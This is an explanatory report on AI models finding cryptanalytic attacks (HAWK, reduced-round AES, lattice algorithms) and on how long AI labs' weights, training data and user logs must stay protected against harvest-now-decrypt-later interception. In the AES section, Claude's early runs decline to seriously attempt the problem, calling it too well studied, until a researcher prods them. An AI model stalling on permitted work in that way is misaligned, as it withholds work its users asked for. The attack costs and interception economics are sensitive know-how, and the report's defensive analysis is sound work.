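Anthropic's announcement gives the earlier cost as 2⁶⁴. Straznickas and Weis recovered the secret keys behind two HAWK-256 public keys, and a recovery takes a few hours on a single 96-core server. For the versions that the designers did propose, they counted the logic gates an attack would need:

| Version | Best earlier attack | New attack, proven upper limit | New attack, likely cost |
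|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

No one could run these attacks in practice. Anthropic's claim that the attack halves the strength of HAWK's keys fits the last column, which relies on estimates of how lattice searches usually behave. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys could restore their strength, but HAWK would then lose the efficiency that made it attractive.

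The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. The researcher who directed it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the central idea as infeasible before another made it work. According to Straznickas and Weis, who mainly directed, organised and checked the work, AI assisted with most of the mathematical discoveries.

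Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. After it became public on 28 July, a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (2026).

Léo Ducas, one of the designers, thinks the attack shows that HAWK's design was weaker than hoped, and that the underlying mathematics is still sound. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), he said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent believes only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later in the week of the announcement, which suggests that the model's findings were within human reach. But Anthropic had had the attack since June, and an attacker who knew of such a weakness a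 month or more before anyone else could do a lot of damage to a scheme in use.

### Weakened versions of AES and other ciphers

AES matters far more to AI labs than HAWK does, because it encrypts their weights in storage and in transit. AES-128 encrypts each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version.

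Such an attack builds an enormous table of intermediate values and looks for matches in it. In earlier versions, one stage had to try 256 possible values of an unknown and look up each one. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer needs to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other savings the attack became 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one counts. Earlier attacks took about 2⁹⁹ steps, so the new one takes roughly 2⁹⁰.

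The attacker would also have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing under one key. AES blocks are 16 bytes long, so a 2.1 TB set of weights contains about 2³⁷ of them:

2¹⁰⁵ ÷ 2³⁷ = 2⁶⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ files of that size

Even then the attack would stop three rounds short of the real cipher.

At first, Claude didn't seriously attempt the problem. Its early runs ended with messages saying that AES was too well studied for anyone to find anything. An Anthropic researcher replied that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and the model rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, it received only three more substantive prompts, all telling it to keep going and aim higher, before it found the fingerprint. The discovery took a week and cost roughly $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to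 convince themselves that it was right.

Mythos Preview also attacked other ciphers, though Anthropic describes these results as preliminary:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA, a standard for low-power devices | 13 of 24 | 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts, 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent | 6 of 32 | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of plaintexts, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical key recovery |

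The gain on LEA is much larger than the gain on AES, and it is easier to trust because the program recovers randomly chosen keys. LEA has had far less scrutiny than AES. On three other well-known designs, including the old hash function SHA-1, the model improved attacks by less than a factor of ten.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considered HAWK the more important of the two main results. He noted that the attack needed no new mathematics and that the model had applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. He regarded the AES result as a modest improvement on work from 2013, with a benefit that is hard to confirm because nobody can run the attack. He expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers deliberately make them messy. He worries more about public-key methods because they depend on a few hard problems with a neat structure, and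 too few people have studied those problems for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain.

### A test on 191 ciphers and schemes

Researchers used machine learning in cryptanalysis before these results. Since 2019 they have trained neural networks on ciphertexts to spot patterns left by a cipher. A language model instead reads a scheme's specification, draws on published attacks and writes a program. According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), slides from a cryptography workshop, such models have been trained on all the papers in the field's main online archive, which helps explain why they are good at combining known methods.

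*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tested AI models' ability to break 191 real cryptographic schemes, most of them losing entries in NIST's competitions. A model received a scheme's source code and had to submit an attack program. A separate program held the secret key and answered only the queries that the rules allowed. An attack counted if it succeeded again with a fresh key, so nobody had to judge the model's reasoning.

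| Targets | Number of schemes | Broken, weakest to strongest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes with a known practical attack | 49 | 32 to 42 |
| Schemes without one, at full strength | 142 | 6 to 12 |
| Weakened versions of those 142 | Up to three per scheme | 24 to 61 versions |

Claude Mythos 5 broke the most schemes in the first group. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, broke 32, so an attacker can do competent cryptanalysis of this kind without access to a leading lab's model.

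The models may have remembered published attacks on the first group, but Fluri and colleagues read the successful attempts and found that many used a different approach from the literature. Some findings were new to the researchers. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently recovered the complete 128-bit key of SpoC, a scheme for small devices, with the same two queries. Mythos 5 also found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a lattice-based KEM.

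These results provide little evidence about the encryption that labs use. Fluri and colleagues left out every competition winner except AES, so they didn't test ML-KEM. The losing schemes had often received little attention, and some of the full-strength breaks exploited gaps in a specification. Claude Opus 4.8 helped design most of the weakened versions and sometimes introduced flaws that the tested models then exploited. Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, though outsiders can rerun the tests.

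### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published a set of papers on lattices, the basis of ML-KEM. Unreleased Claude models had produced the research, and the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier, as Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The main result is an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain structured-lattice problems, including some versions of learning with errors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, gives its running time as

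n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, k is the number of polynomials in the secret, and poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k that the formula doesn't spell out. For a fixed k, mathematicians call such a running time quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than the exponential times of earlier attacks. The simplest examples of the two kinds show the difference:

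| n | n^(log₂ n) | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

Every version of ML-KEM keeps n at 256, and the stronger versions raise k from 2 to 3 or 4, which makes the exponent of the new attack larger. If poly(k) were k², for example, going from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 would quadruple the exponent. The new algorithm would undermine ML-KEM if it gained strength by increasing n instead, because even very long polynomials would add little protection. The speed-up therefore applies to a family of schemes with larger n that nobody uses.

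#### Why 2⁶⁴ is not the cost of breaking ML-KEM

It is tempting to put n = 256 into n^(log n), using logarithms to base 2:

256^(log₂ 256) = 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴

The formula describes only how the number of operations grows, so 2⁶⁴ is not an estimate of the total. If it were, it would be alarming, because a government could carry out that many operations on ordinary computers. The same calculation with natural logarithms, which suit the formula equally well, gives about 2⁴⁴.

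The calculation also leaves out poly(k) and any constant that multiplies the exponent. If together they come to c, the cost is 2^(64c):

c = 2 gives 2¹²⁸

c = 4 gives 2²⁵⁶

c = 16 gives 2¹⁰²⁴

The only way to learn how many operations the attack really needs is to work through the algorithm for k = 2 and n = 256 and count them. CIRG did this with the help of AI models, which also helped to optimise the attack. It concluded that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking ML-KEM-512 would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits). In the terms used above, c must be well over 15. Earlier attacks on ML-KEM need vastly fewer steps, and even those are far from feasible.

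CIRG expects researchers to improve the algorithm soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to attack. For the attack to become practical, its exponent would have to fall by more than nine-tenths, and the attacker would still need a large quantum computer. Otto says Anthropic is somewhat less confident than before in the long-term security of ML-KEM and its companion signature standard, ML-DSA, though it still counts them among "the strongest public key algorithms available".

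### Unstructured lattices and the advice to users

The new algorithm exploits the extra algebra in structured lattices, and Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Anthropic also found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream system built on either kind of lattice. Three of the papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG considers all this meaningful evidence in favor of systems built on unstructured lattices, such as FrodoKEM.

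How much a failed search proves depends on how hard the models searched, and Anthropic's statement is too general to show that. CIRG asked the labs to share what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. CIRG member Chris Peikert had made a similar request in an article on 20 November, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. He wants the labs to publish their failed attacks and give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models. Otherwise, he argued, people may abandon sound schemes.

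CIRG advises everyone to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommends the highest security level an application can support, which for ML-KEM means ML-KEM-1024. It also wants hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, systems that let operators replace an algorithm quickly, and more NIST standards based on other mathematical problems, even if the resulting algorithms are slower.

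The alternatives are under attack as well. Security Cryptography Whatever (2026), a podcast on which Peikert appeared in August, reported an important new "distinguisher" against Classic McEliece, a method for telling the scheme's disguised error-correcting code apart from a random one. A distinguisher doesn't by itself recover a key, but the hosts warned that efficient ones have a worrying history in this branch of cryptography. A lab that adds a third KEM to protect its most sensitive files therefore can't assume that McEliece, the oldest design, is immune to new attacks.

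### Earlier claims against lattices

Several people had already claimed stronger quantum attacks on lattices than Anthropic's.

| Claim | Target | Claimed speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yilei Chen, April 2024 | Lattice problems in general | Polynomial | Withdrawn within days |
| Ming-Xing Luo, May 2026 | Structured lattices | Polynomial | Not accepted |
| Daniel Simon, August 2026 | Lattice problems in general | Polynomial | Refuted |
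| Anthropic, November 2026 | Structured lattices | Quasi-polynomial | CIRG found no practical threat |

Chen's paper caused alarm because it seemed to cover unstructured lattices too. Two readers independently found the same mistake, and Chen withdrew the claim.

Simon (2026), who works at Amazon Web Services, claimed a fast quantum solution to the dihedral coset problem, a puzzle about hidden patterns in quantum states, in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. Oded Regev had shown that such a solution would also solve important lattice problems. The paper was a preliminary draft that went online on 6 August without peer review. According to Security Cryptography Whatever, the claim worried people for about a week before it appeared to have failed. fprox (2026) has since added "No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* and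 links to a refutation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Luo (2026) claimed in *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)* to have a polynomial-time attack on the same kind of structured lattices that Anthropic's algorithm targets. For large enough n, such an attack would be faster than Anthropic's, which is quasi-polynomial. If cryptographers had accepted Luo's result, CIRG would have had no reason to describe Anthropic's slower algorithm as a new weakness.

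Anthropic's claim is more modest than these three, and specialists had two weeks to check it for errors before publication. CIRG reported no errors and understood the algorithm well enough to optimise it, but called its assessment initial.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and ordinary computers

In a footnote, CIRG distinguishes Anthropic's algorithm from another recent group of attacks on structured lattices. The attacks in that group run on ordinary computers in "slightly subexponential" time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Such attacks matter most to a lab that uses ML-KEM without a hybrid.

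The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The goal is to determine whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that even the best method needs 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero. If they are right, better methods could shrink the exponent, but it would always grow in proportion to n.

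On 26 October OpenAI published a method whose exponent grows a little more slowly than that. Its model had found the proof ten days earlier, and the company checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The bound in the checked version is slightly weaker than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis, as Root.cz explains in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic also announced a disproof, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to organise an independent review of OpenAI's proof, but stressed that their involvement did not certify it.

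By November some specialists treated the matter as settled. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and Frei (2026) call the hypothesis false and conclude that very little of the work that relied on it needs to change. A weaker hypothesis, which rules out methods that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, remains plausible. No known method is as fast as even 2^(n^0.99) steps.

An unrelated result gives a sense of how small such gains can be. Lin and Vasudevan (2026), in *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, improved an older technique to solve some versions of learning with errors in

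2^(O(n / ln ln n)) steps

The double logarithm ln ln n is about 1.9 for n = 768 and 3.0 for n = 1 billion. Ignoring the constant hidden by the O notation, the method therefore cuts the exponent to about half at the size of ML-KEM-768 and to a third with a billion unknowns. The hidden constant could easily cancel this gain. CIRG does not estimate how much computation the attacks based on OpenAI's refutation would take at ML-KEM's sizes, so the attacks are a reason to watch this line of research but not evidence of a practical break.

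### The undisclosed discoveries of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's release, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption. The agency said leading AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Operators should isolate and monitor systems they can't upgrade at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

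The NSA also signed a calmer joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates US cyber policy, and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies confirm that the discoveries affect some cryptography in use but judge that they pose no "immediate and widespread threat". They expect criminals and hostile states to obtain similar AI capabilities eventually. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't identify the affected systems or set out technical requirements.

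Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle replied the same day that they "strongly support" the government's guidance and are helping others to carry it out. They gave no details of the discoveries either.

Much of what people believe about these discoveries rests on weaker sources than the official statements:

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | NSA, ONCD and CISA | Official statements |
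| There is no immediate and widespread threat | NSA, ONCD and CISA | Official statement, after consulting the companies |
| The NSA's warning concerns something other than Anthropic's lattice papers | An unnamed US official | Press report |
| The discovery is "a big deal" | Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare | He says he was briefed |
| Someone has a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers | Social media users | Rumour |

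The official declined to say which companies were involved when speaking to the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The factoring rumour predates the statements. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase described it on 28 November and said it had seen no specific information pointing to a practical threat, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026).

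On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had specific information about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis that would not put deployed systems in imminent danger. That description fits the lattice papers. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous breaks, as Freedom Bunker reports in *Cryptography's Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Charles Guillemet of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, doubted these rumours and predicted that no ordinary computer would ever break RSA or elliptic curves at the sizes in use. Jameson Lopp, another security executive in that industry, also doubted them and pointed out that an algorithm can be fast in theory and still too slow to run, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*. Both spoke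 before the agencies confirmed that there was something to disclose.

AI has helped with factoring without endangering current keys. In September, Steve Weis, one of the two people behind the HAWK paper, factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number, with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors. In November, GPT-6 Astra helped reduce the number of gates in the quantum attack on RSA-2048.

The agencies want everyone to move to NIST's post-quantum standards faster, which would make little sense if they thought the discovery weakened those standards. It more likely affects older methods such as RSA or elliptic curves, or less common algorithms that a lab may not use at all. If the discovery did let ordinary computers break X25519, recordings protected by X25519 alone would become readable without a CRQC.

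### Who should hear about an attack first

The lattice release drew criticism for how the news came out. Rumours had circulated for days when Weis, who works at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website without comment on 29 November. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis then said that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a CIRG member at MIT, called some of the rumours "flat out wrong" and argued that researchers must use AI to look for weaknesses before adversaries find them.

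Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishes that everyone had waited for the papers. She points out that a computer-checked proof doesn't establish what a theorem means for real systems' security. The theorem about Anthropic's algorithm, for example, can be correct while the attack remains useless against ML-KEM.

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose reviewers in advance, which lets specialists look for mistakes before the public panics. It also gives a few people early access to important results, and for that reason an advisory panel of mathematicians recommended against the practice the day before OpenAI announced its refutation, according to Enter.co. The case for early private warnings is stronger for an attack on encryption that is already in use, since operators need time to replace the affected systems.

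Meanwhile the labs have to keep the discovery secret. CBS News raises the possibility of thieves stealing unpublished codebreaking algorithms from them. Such an algorithm may fit into a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop the theft. A state that has recorded years of encrypted traffic could start decrypting it immediately with the stolen algorithm.

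## The cost of recording traffic, and how long lab data must stay secret

A state that wants to decrypt traffic later has to record it now and store it for years without knowing when it will be able to read it. This makes sense only if storage is cheap and the data still matters when the encryption can be broken. Storage is very cheap, but how long the data matters varies from months for the weights of an ordinary model to decades for a user's medical questions.

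### The price of an archive

In *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) calculated what an attacker would pay to store intercepted traffic. They left out the cost of intercepting it because that varies greatly between an attacker who has to tap a cable and a government that can order telecoms companies to cooperate.

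Encrypted data looks random, so an attacker can't compress it. The attacker also has to keep the whole handshake, because the session keys are derived partly from a hash of its messages. The handshake takes up about 2,160 bytes in TLS 1.3 and at least 5,100 bytes in SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers and copy files. The handshake and packaging can multiply the storage needed for very short sessions several times over, but they add only 3–7% to transfers above 100 kilobytes.

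The researchers started from an estimate of 8.8 zettabytes (8.8 billion terabytes) of internet traffic a year and a cloud storage price of $12.16 per terabyte per year:

| Share of the world's traffic | Volume recorded in a year | Cost of storing it for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 million TB | $1.1 billion |
| 10% | 880 million TB | $11 billion |
| 100% | 8.8 billion TB | $107 billion |

A state with its own tape library would pay far less. Blank tape costs $5.25 per terabyte and lasts for more than 50 years, so storing 1% of a year's traffic would require a one-time tape purchase of about $460 million.

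The bill grows over time because the attacker has to keep each year's recordings until the break. If traffic and prices stayed constant, an attacker who recorded 1% of the world's traffic for ten years would store the first year's harvest for ten years, the second year's for nine, and so on:

(10 + 9 + … + 1) × $1.1 billion ≈ $60 billion

Blanco-Romero and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with growing traffic and changing prices, and arrived at between $10 billion and $100 billion.

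Someone interested in one AI lab needs only a tiny fraction of that. Storing a 2.1 TB set of weights costs about $26 a year in the cloud, or a one-time $11 on tape. If a lab's chatbot handles a billion exchanges a day and each produces 100 kilobytes of traffic, a generous estimate for text, the total is 36,500 TB a year. An attacker could store that for about $444,000 a year, so a state that can intercept a lab's traffic can afford to keep all of it.

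### The price of reading it

Blanco-Romero and colleagues recorded test sessions and modified the software to log the secret numbers that a CRQC would calculate. From the recorded packets and these numbers, they reconstructed the session keys and decrypted the data in every protocol they tried. This confirms that an attacker with a CRQC would need nothing from the lab except the recorded traffic.

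The quantum computing time for one recorded session is:

total time = E × T

E is the number of key exchanges the attacker has to break, and T is the time the machine needs for each. The researchers assumed that T would be hours to days, based on about 100 billion Toffoli gates per key. Babbush and colleagues estimate 70 to 90 million gates, more than a thousand times fewer, and a time of 18 to 23 minutes. The paper's "aggressive" scenario of one hour per key is therefore slower than this newer estimate.

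Even at 18 minutes per key, one machine could break fewer than 30,000 keys a year. If the chatbot in the example opened one connection for every ten exchanges with users, it would create 36.5 billion connections a year, and the machine could decrypt fewer than one in a million of them. The attacker would have to choose whose conversations to read. An intelligence service with a list of politicians, engineers or dissidents could do that, but most users' conversations would probably stay unread until such machines became much faster or more numerous.

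Some TLS settings let an attacker who breaks one session or key read data from other sessions. When a browser reconnects to a site, TLS can reuse a secret from the previous session to skip part of the handshake. In one such mode, called 0-RTT, the browser sends its first data without a new key exchange, so an attacker who breaks the original session can also read that data in later ones. Blanco-Romero and colleagues advise switching off this mode and the older RSA web connections, where breaking one key exposes every session.

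### Ways to raise the attacker's bill

#### Frequent rekeying

SSH can run a fresh key exchange during a connection, which forces the attacker to run Shor's algorithm again. In the researchers' tests, the most frequent rekeying split a 5 MB session into 37 parts and added 2.1% to the data. At 18 to 23 minutes per key, the attacker would need 11 to 14 hours to decrypt the whole session.

The effect is much larger for a set of weights, because an incomplete copy is little use. The table applies the same arithmetic to a 2.1 TB file and assumes each new key exchange pauses the transfer for 30 milliseconds. The last row uses the interval the researchers measured when they set SSH to rekey every 64 KB.

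| New key exchange after | Exchanges to break | Time on one fast machine | Delay to the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rekeying | 1 | 18–23 minutes | None |
| 1 GB | 2,100 | 26–34 days | 1 minute |
| 100 MB | 21,000 | 9–11 months | 11 minutes |
| 127 KB | 16.5 million | About 570–720 years | 6 days |

A second machine wouldn't shorten these times for a single connection. SSH encrypts each new exchange with the previous key, so the attacker must break the exchanges in order. But if the lab splits a transfer over many connections to speed it up, an attacker with several machines can work on the connections in parallel.

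TLS 1.3 lacks this feature. It can change keys during a session, but it calculates each new key from the old one with a hash, so an attacker who breaks the opening handshake can compute all later keys. Engineers have drafted an extension that runs a new key exchange during the session, but nobody had deployed it when Blanco-Romero and colleagues wrote their paper.

Rekeying adds little protection for short sessions. If an attacker wants only the first L bytes of a session and the software rekeys after every R bytes, the attacker must break L/R key exchanges, rounded up. A password sent near the start of a session may fall within the first few kilobytes, and if R is larger than that, the attacker needs to break only one exchange.

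#### Larger keys

A lab can also use a 384-bit elliptic curve instead of a 256-bit one. If the number of gates grows with the cube of the key length, this multiplies the attacker's work by (384/256)³ ≈ 3.4, which lengthens an attack of 18 to 23 minutes to a little over an hour. This helps much less than rekeying, and a hybrid with ML-KEM protects recordings better than either.

#### Hiding the destination

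When a browser opens an ordinary TLS connection, it sends the name of the website unencrypted, so an attacker can use the name to choose which sessions to store. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) encrypts the name with a public key that the browser looks up in advance. If thousands of sites share the same network addresses, the attacker can no longer easily pick out one of them and may have to store everything. Recording all traffic costs a hundred times as much as recording 1%, as the table of storage costs shows.

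Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) gives a lab little protection if its servers have their own IP addresses, since those addresses reveal the destination. It also doesn't hinder an eavesdropper with a tap close to the lab, where most of the traffic belongs to the lab. On shared networks, packet sizes and timing may still reveal chatbot traffic.

Attackers can also save money by keeping only the sessions that a CRQC will be able to read. The two sides negotiate the type of key exchange in the open, so an eavesdropper can identify hybrid sessions and discard them. As more organisations switch to hybrid key exchange, attackers can concentrate on those that haven't.

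### What is publicly known about bulk interception

US officials have become more definite about harvesting over the past three years. In 2023, the NSA and two other agencies warned that attackers "could target" sensitive information now and decrypt it with a future quantum computer, according to CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre. In June 2026, an executive order on post-quantum encryption said that foreign actors "may already be collecting" encrypted information, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). On 2 December, the NSA said that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information", as quoted by CBS News.

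The agency named no country, target or incident. It may have learned something new between June and December, or it may have used stronger wording to get people to act sooner. Mothukuri and Parizi say the earlier warnings were cautious because intelligence work is secret. That is plausible, but agencies that only suspected harvesting would have written equally cautious warnings.

Documents and official reports provide firmer evidence of large-scale interception by states, mostly the US and Britain. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret files, which showed that the British agency GCHQ was tapping fibre-optic cables. It stored the full contents of the traffic for three days and details such as addresses and times for 30 days. Britain later set out its bulk interception powers in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. An official US oversight board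 has described how the NSA collects messages from the internet backbone with telecoms companies' help, although that programme searches for chosen targets and does not keep everything.

Leaked NSA rules from 2009 limited how long the agency could keep certain communications but let it keep encrypted ones for as long as they were useful for codebreaking. The rules show that at least one agency had planned for long-term storage of encrypted messages, but not how much it stored.

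Codebreakers have used old recordings before. During the Second World War, the US Army collected encrypted Soviet telegrams that it couldn't read. In a project later called Venona, American codebreakers found that the Soviets had reused some of their keys, and they kept decrypting wartime messages until 1980.

Blanco-Romero and colleagues call large-scale interception by states well documented, but the three sources they cite all concern American surveillance. Nobody has leaked comparable files from China or Russia. Russia's Yarovaya laws do require telecoms companies to store their customers' traffic, which gives the authorities an archive. No public document shows that any state has recorded an AI lab's traffic, but given the low cost of storage and the known interception programmes, a lab should assume that capable states record any interesting traffic they can reach.

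### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca found a simple way to decide how urgent the problem is. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep data confidential for a long time have to migrate even earlier than others. His inequality compares three periods, all measured from today:

x + y > z

Some of the data will become readable while its exposure can still do harm if x + y is greater than z, where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is the time until the organisation has finished replacing its old encryption with encryption that will withstand the future attack, and z is the time until somebody can break the old encryption.

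The organisation keeps sending data under the old encryption for y years, and the last of it must stay secret for another x years, until year y + x. If x = 5, y = 5 and the encryption is broken in year z = 8, data sent today no longer needs to be secret after year 5, three years before the break. Data sent four years from now must stay secret until year 9, but an attacker can read it in year 8.

Traffic that an eavesdropper records today is therefore at risk only if x > z. Blanco-Romero and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that capture today "guarantees future compromise" whenever x exceeds z − y. If the secrecy lifetime x is shorter than z, a lab can still avoid all exposure by migrating in time. If x is greater than z, migrating can't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

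#### Choosing the numbers

Estimates of z are the least certain. The examples below use 4, 9 and 14 years, to match the start, middle and end of the 2030–2040 window that Blanco-Romero and colleagues take from expert surveys. AI could shorten all three. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, argues that discoveries made with AI are reducing the useful life of digital defences. If one of the undisclosed discoveries let ordinary computers break X25519, z could be close to zero.

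The time needed to migrate to post-quantum encryption varies widely. The NSA says that updating TLS servers often reduces the risk immediately through a change of settings, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. NIST warns that deploying new algorithms across the technology sector could take 10 to 20 years, as Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* reports. A lab can upgrade the links between its own sites quickly, but it has to wait for customers, suppliers and hardware makers to upgrade theirs.

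#### Five assets

The numbers in this table are assumptions, with the range of plausible values in brackets. All are in years.

| Asset | Secrecy lifetime x | Migration time y | x + y | Exposed if the break comes in 4 / 9 / 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 0.3 (0.3–5) | 1 (0.5–3) | 1.3 (0.8–8) | No / no / no |
| Weights with dangerous capabilities | 5 (1–15) | 1 (0.5–3) | 6 (1.5–18) | Yes / no / no |
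| Licensed or personal training data | 10 (3–50) | 2 (1–5) | 12 (4–55) | Yes / yes / no |
| User logs | 30 (1–50) | 3 (1–5) | 33 (2–55) | Yes / yes / yes |
| Long-lived keys | 10 (0.25–30) | 5 (1–10) | 15 (1.3–40) | Yes / yes / yes |

**Current weights.** The 0.3-year figure is how long openly released models take to catch up. If weights stay valuable for only that long, they are safe in all three scenarios, even with a three-year migration. If they stay valuable for five years, the same migration brings the total to eight years, and a break in four years would expose them.

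**Weights with dangerous capabilities.** A model that helps its user design a pathogen could still do harm after better models exist, until society has a defence. Our guess is that this takes five years. For a model good at finding software flaws, one year may be closer, because developers repair the flaws. If the weights must stay secret for 15 years, they are exposed in every scenario.

**Training data.** Licensed text and specialist exercises lose their commercial value when competitors produce something better, so keeping them secret for three to ten years seems reasonable. Personal data in a training set can remain sensitive for the rest of the person's life. For a secrecy period of 50 years, the answer is yes in every column. Migration may take longer for training data than for weights because the data comes from suppliers that have their own systems.

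**User logs.** Blanco-Romero and colleagues put the secrecy lifetime of health records at 25 to 50 years, and people ask chatbots about their health. Encryption doesn't separate these messages from harmless ones, such as a request for a recipe, so a lab has to protect them all for as long as the most sensitive ones need. Even if every customer switched to hybrid key exchange tomorrow, a secrecy lifetime of 30 years would exceed all three values of z. Sensitive conversations that were sent without hybrid key exchange and that somebody has already recorded are therefore likely to become readable within their writers' lifetimes.

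**Long-lived keys.** A lab can choose how long these keys must stay secret. A login key that is replaced every three months soon becomes useless to a thief. A key that encrypts an archive of old checkpoints must stay secret for as long as the archive matters, even if the lab later replaces it, because someone may have already copied the files encrypted with it. The migration time is long to allow for keys in hardware that a lab can't update. If the encryption is broken in 14 years, a key that must stay secret for ten years is safe if it is sent today, but not if it is sent after year 4.

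The table assumes that all recorded traffic becomes readable on a single date, but the first CRQC would have a long queue of traffic to decrypt. A transfer of weights over one connection might be decrypted early, while an ordinary user's conversation could wait for many years. The effective value of z is therefore larger than the table assumes for the logs of people who are of no interest to attackers.

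### How quickly weights lose their value

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that lag persists, by the spring of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best. An attacker who decrypts today's weights in 2035 would get a nine-year-old model. A state able to build a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) by then would very likely have far better models of its own.

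This is a strong argument against worrying about recorded weights in particular. It doesn't apply to weights that an intruder steals and uses immediately, because four months may then matter a great deal.

The lag could grow, however. Open models may have kept up partly through distillation, which American labs and the US government are trying to stop. Companies that now publish their weights could also stop doing so. The lag is an average over many abilities, so a closed model might keep a lead of several years in one dangerous field. But for the weights to be worth decrypting in 2035, the lag would have to grow to about nine years, far longer than any lag seen so far.

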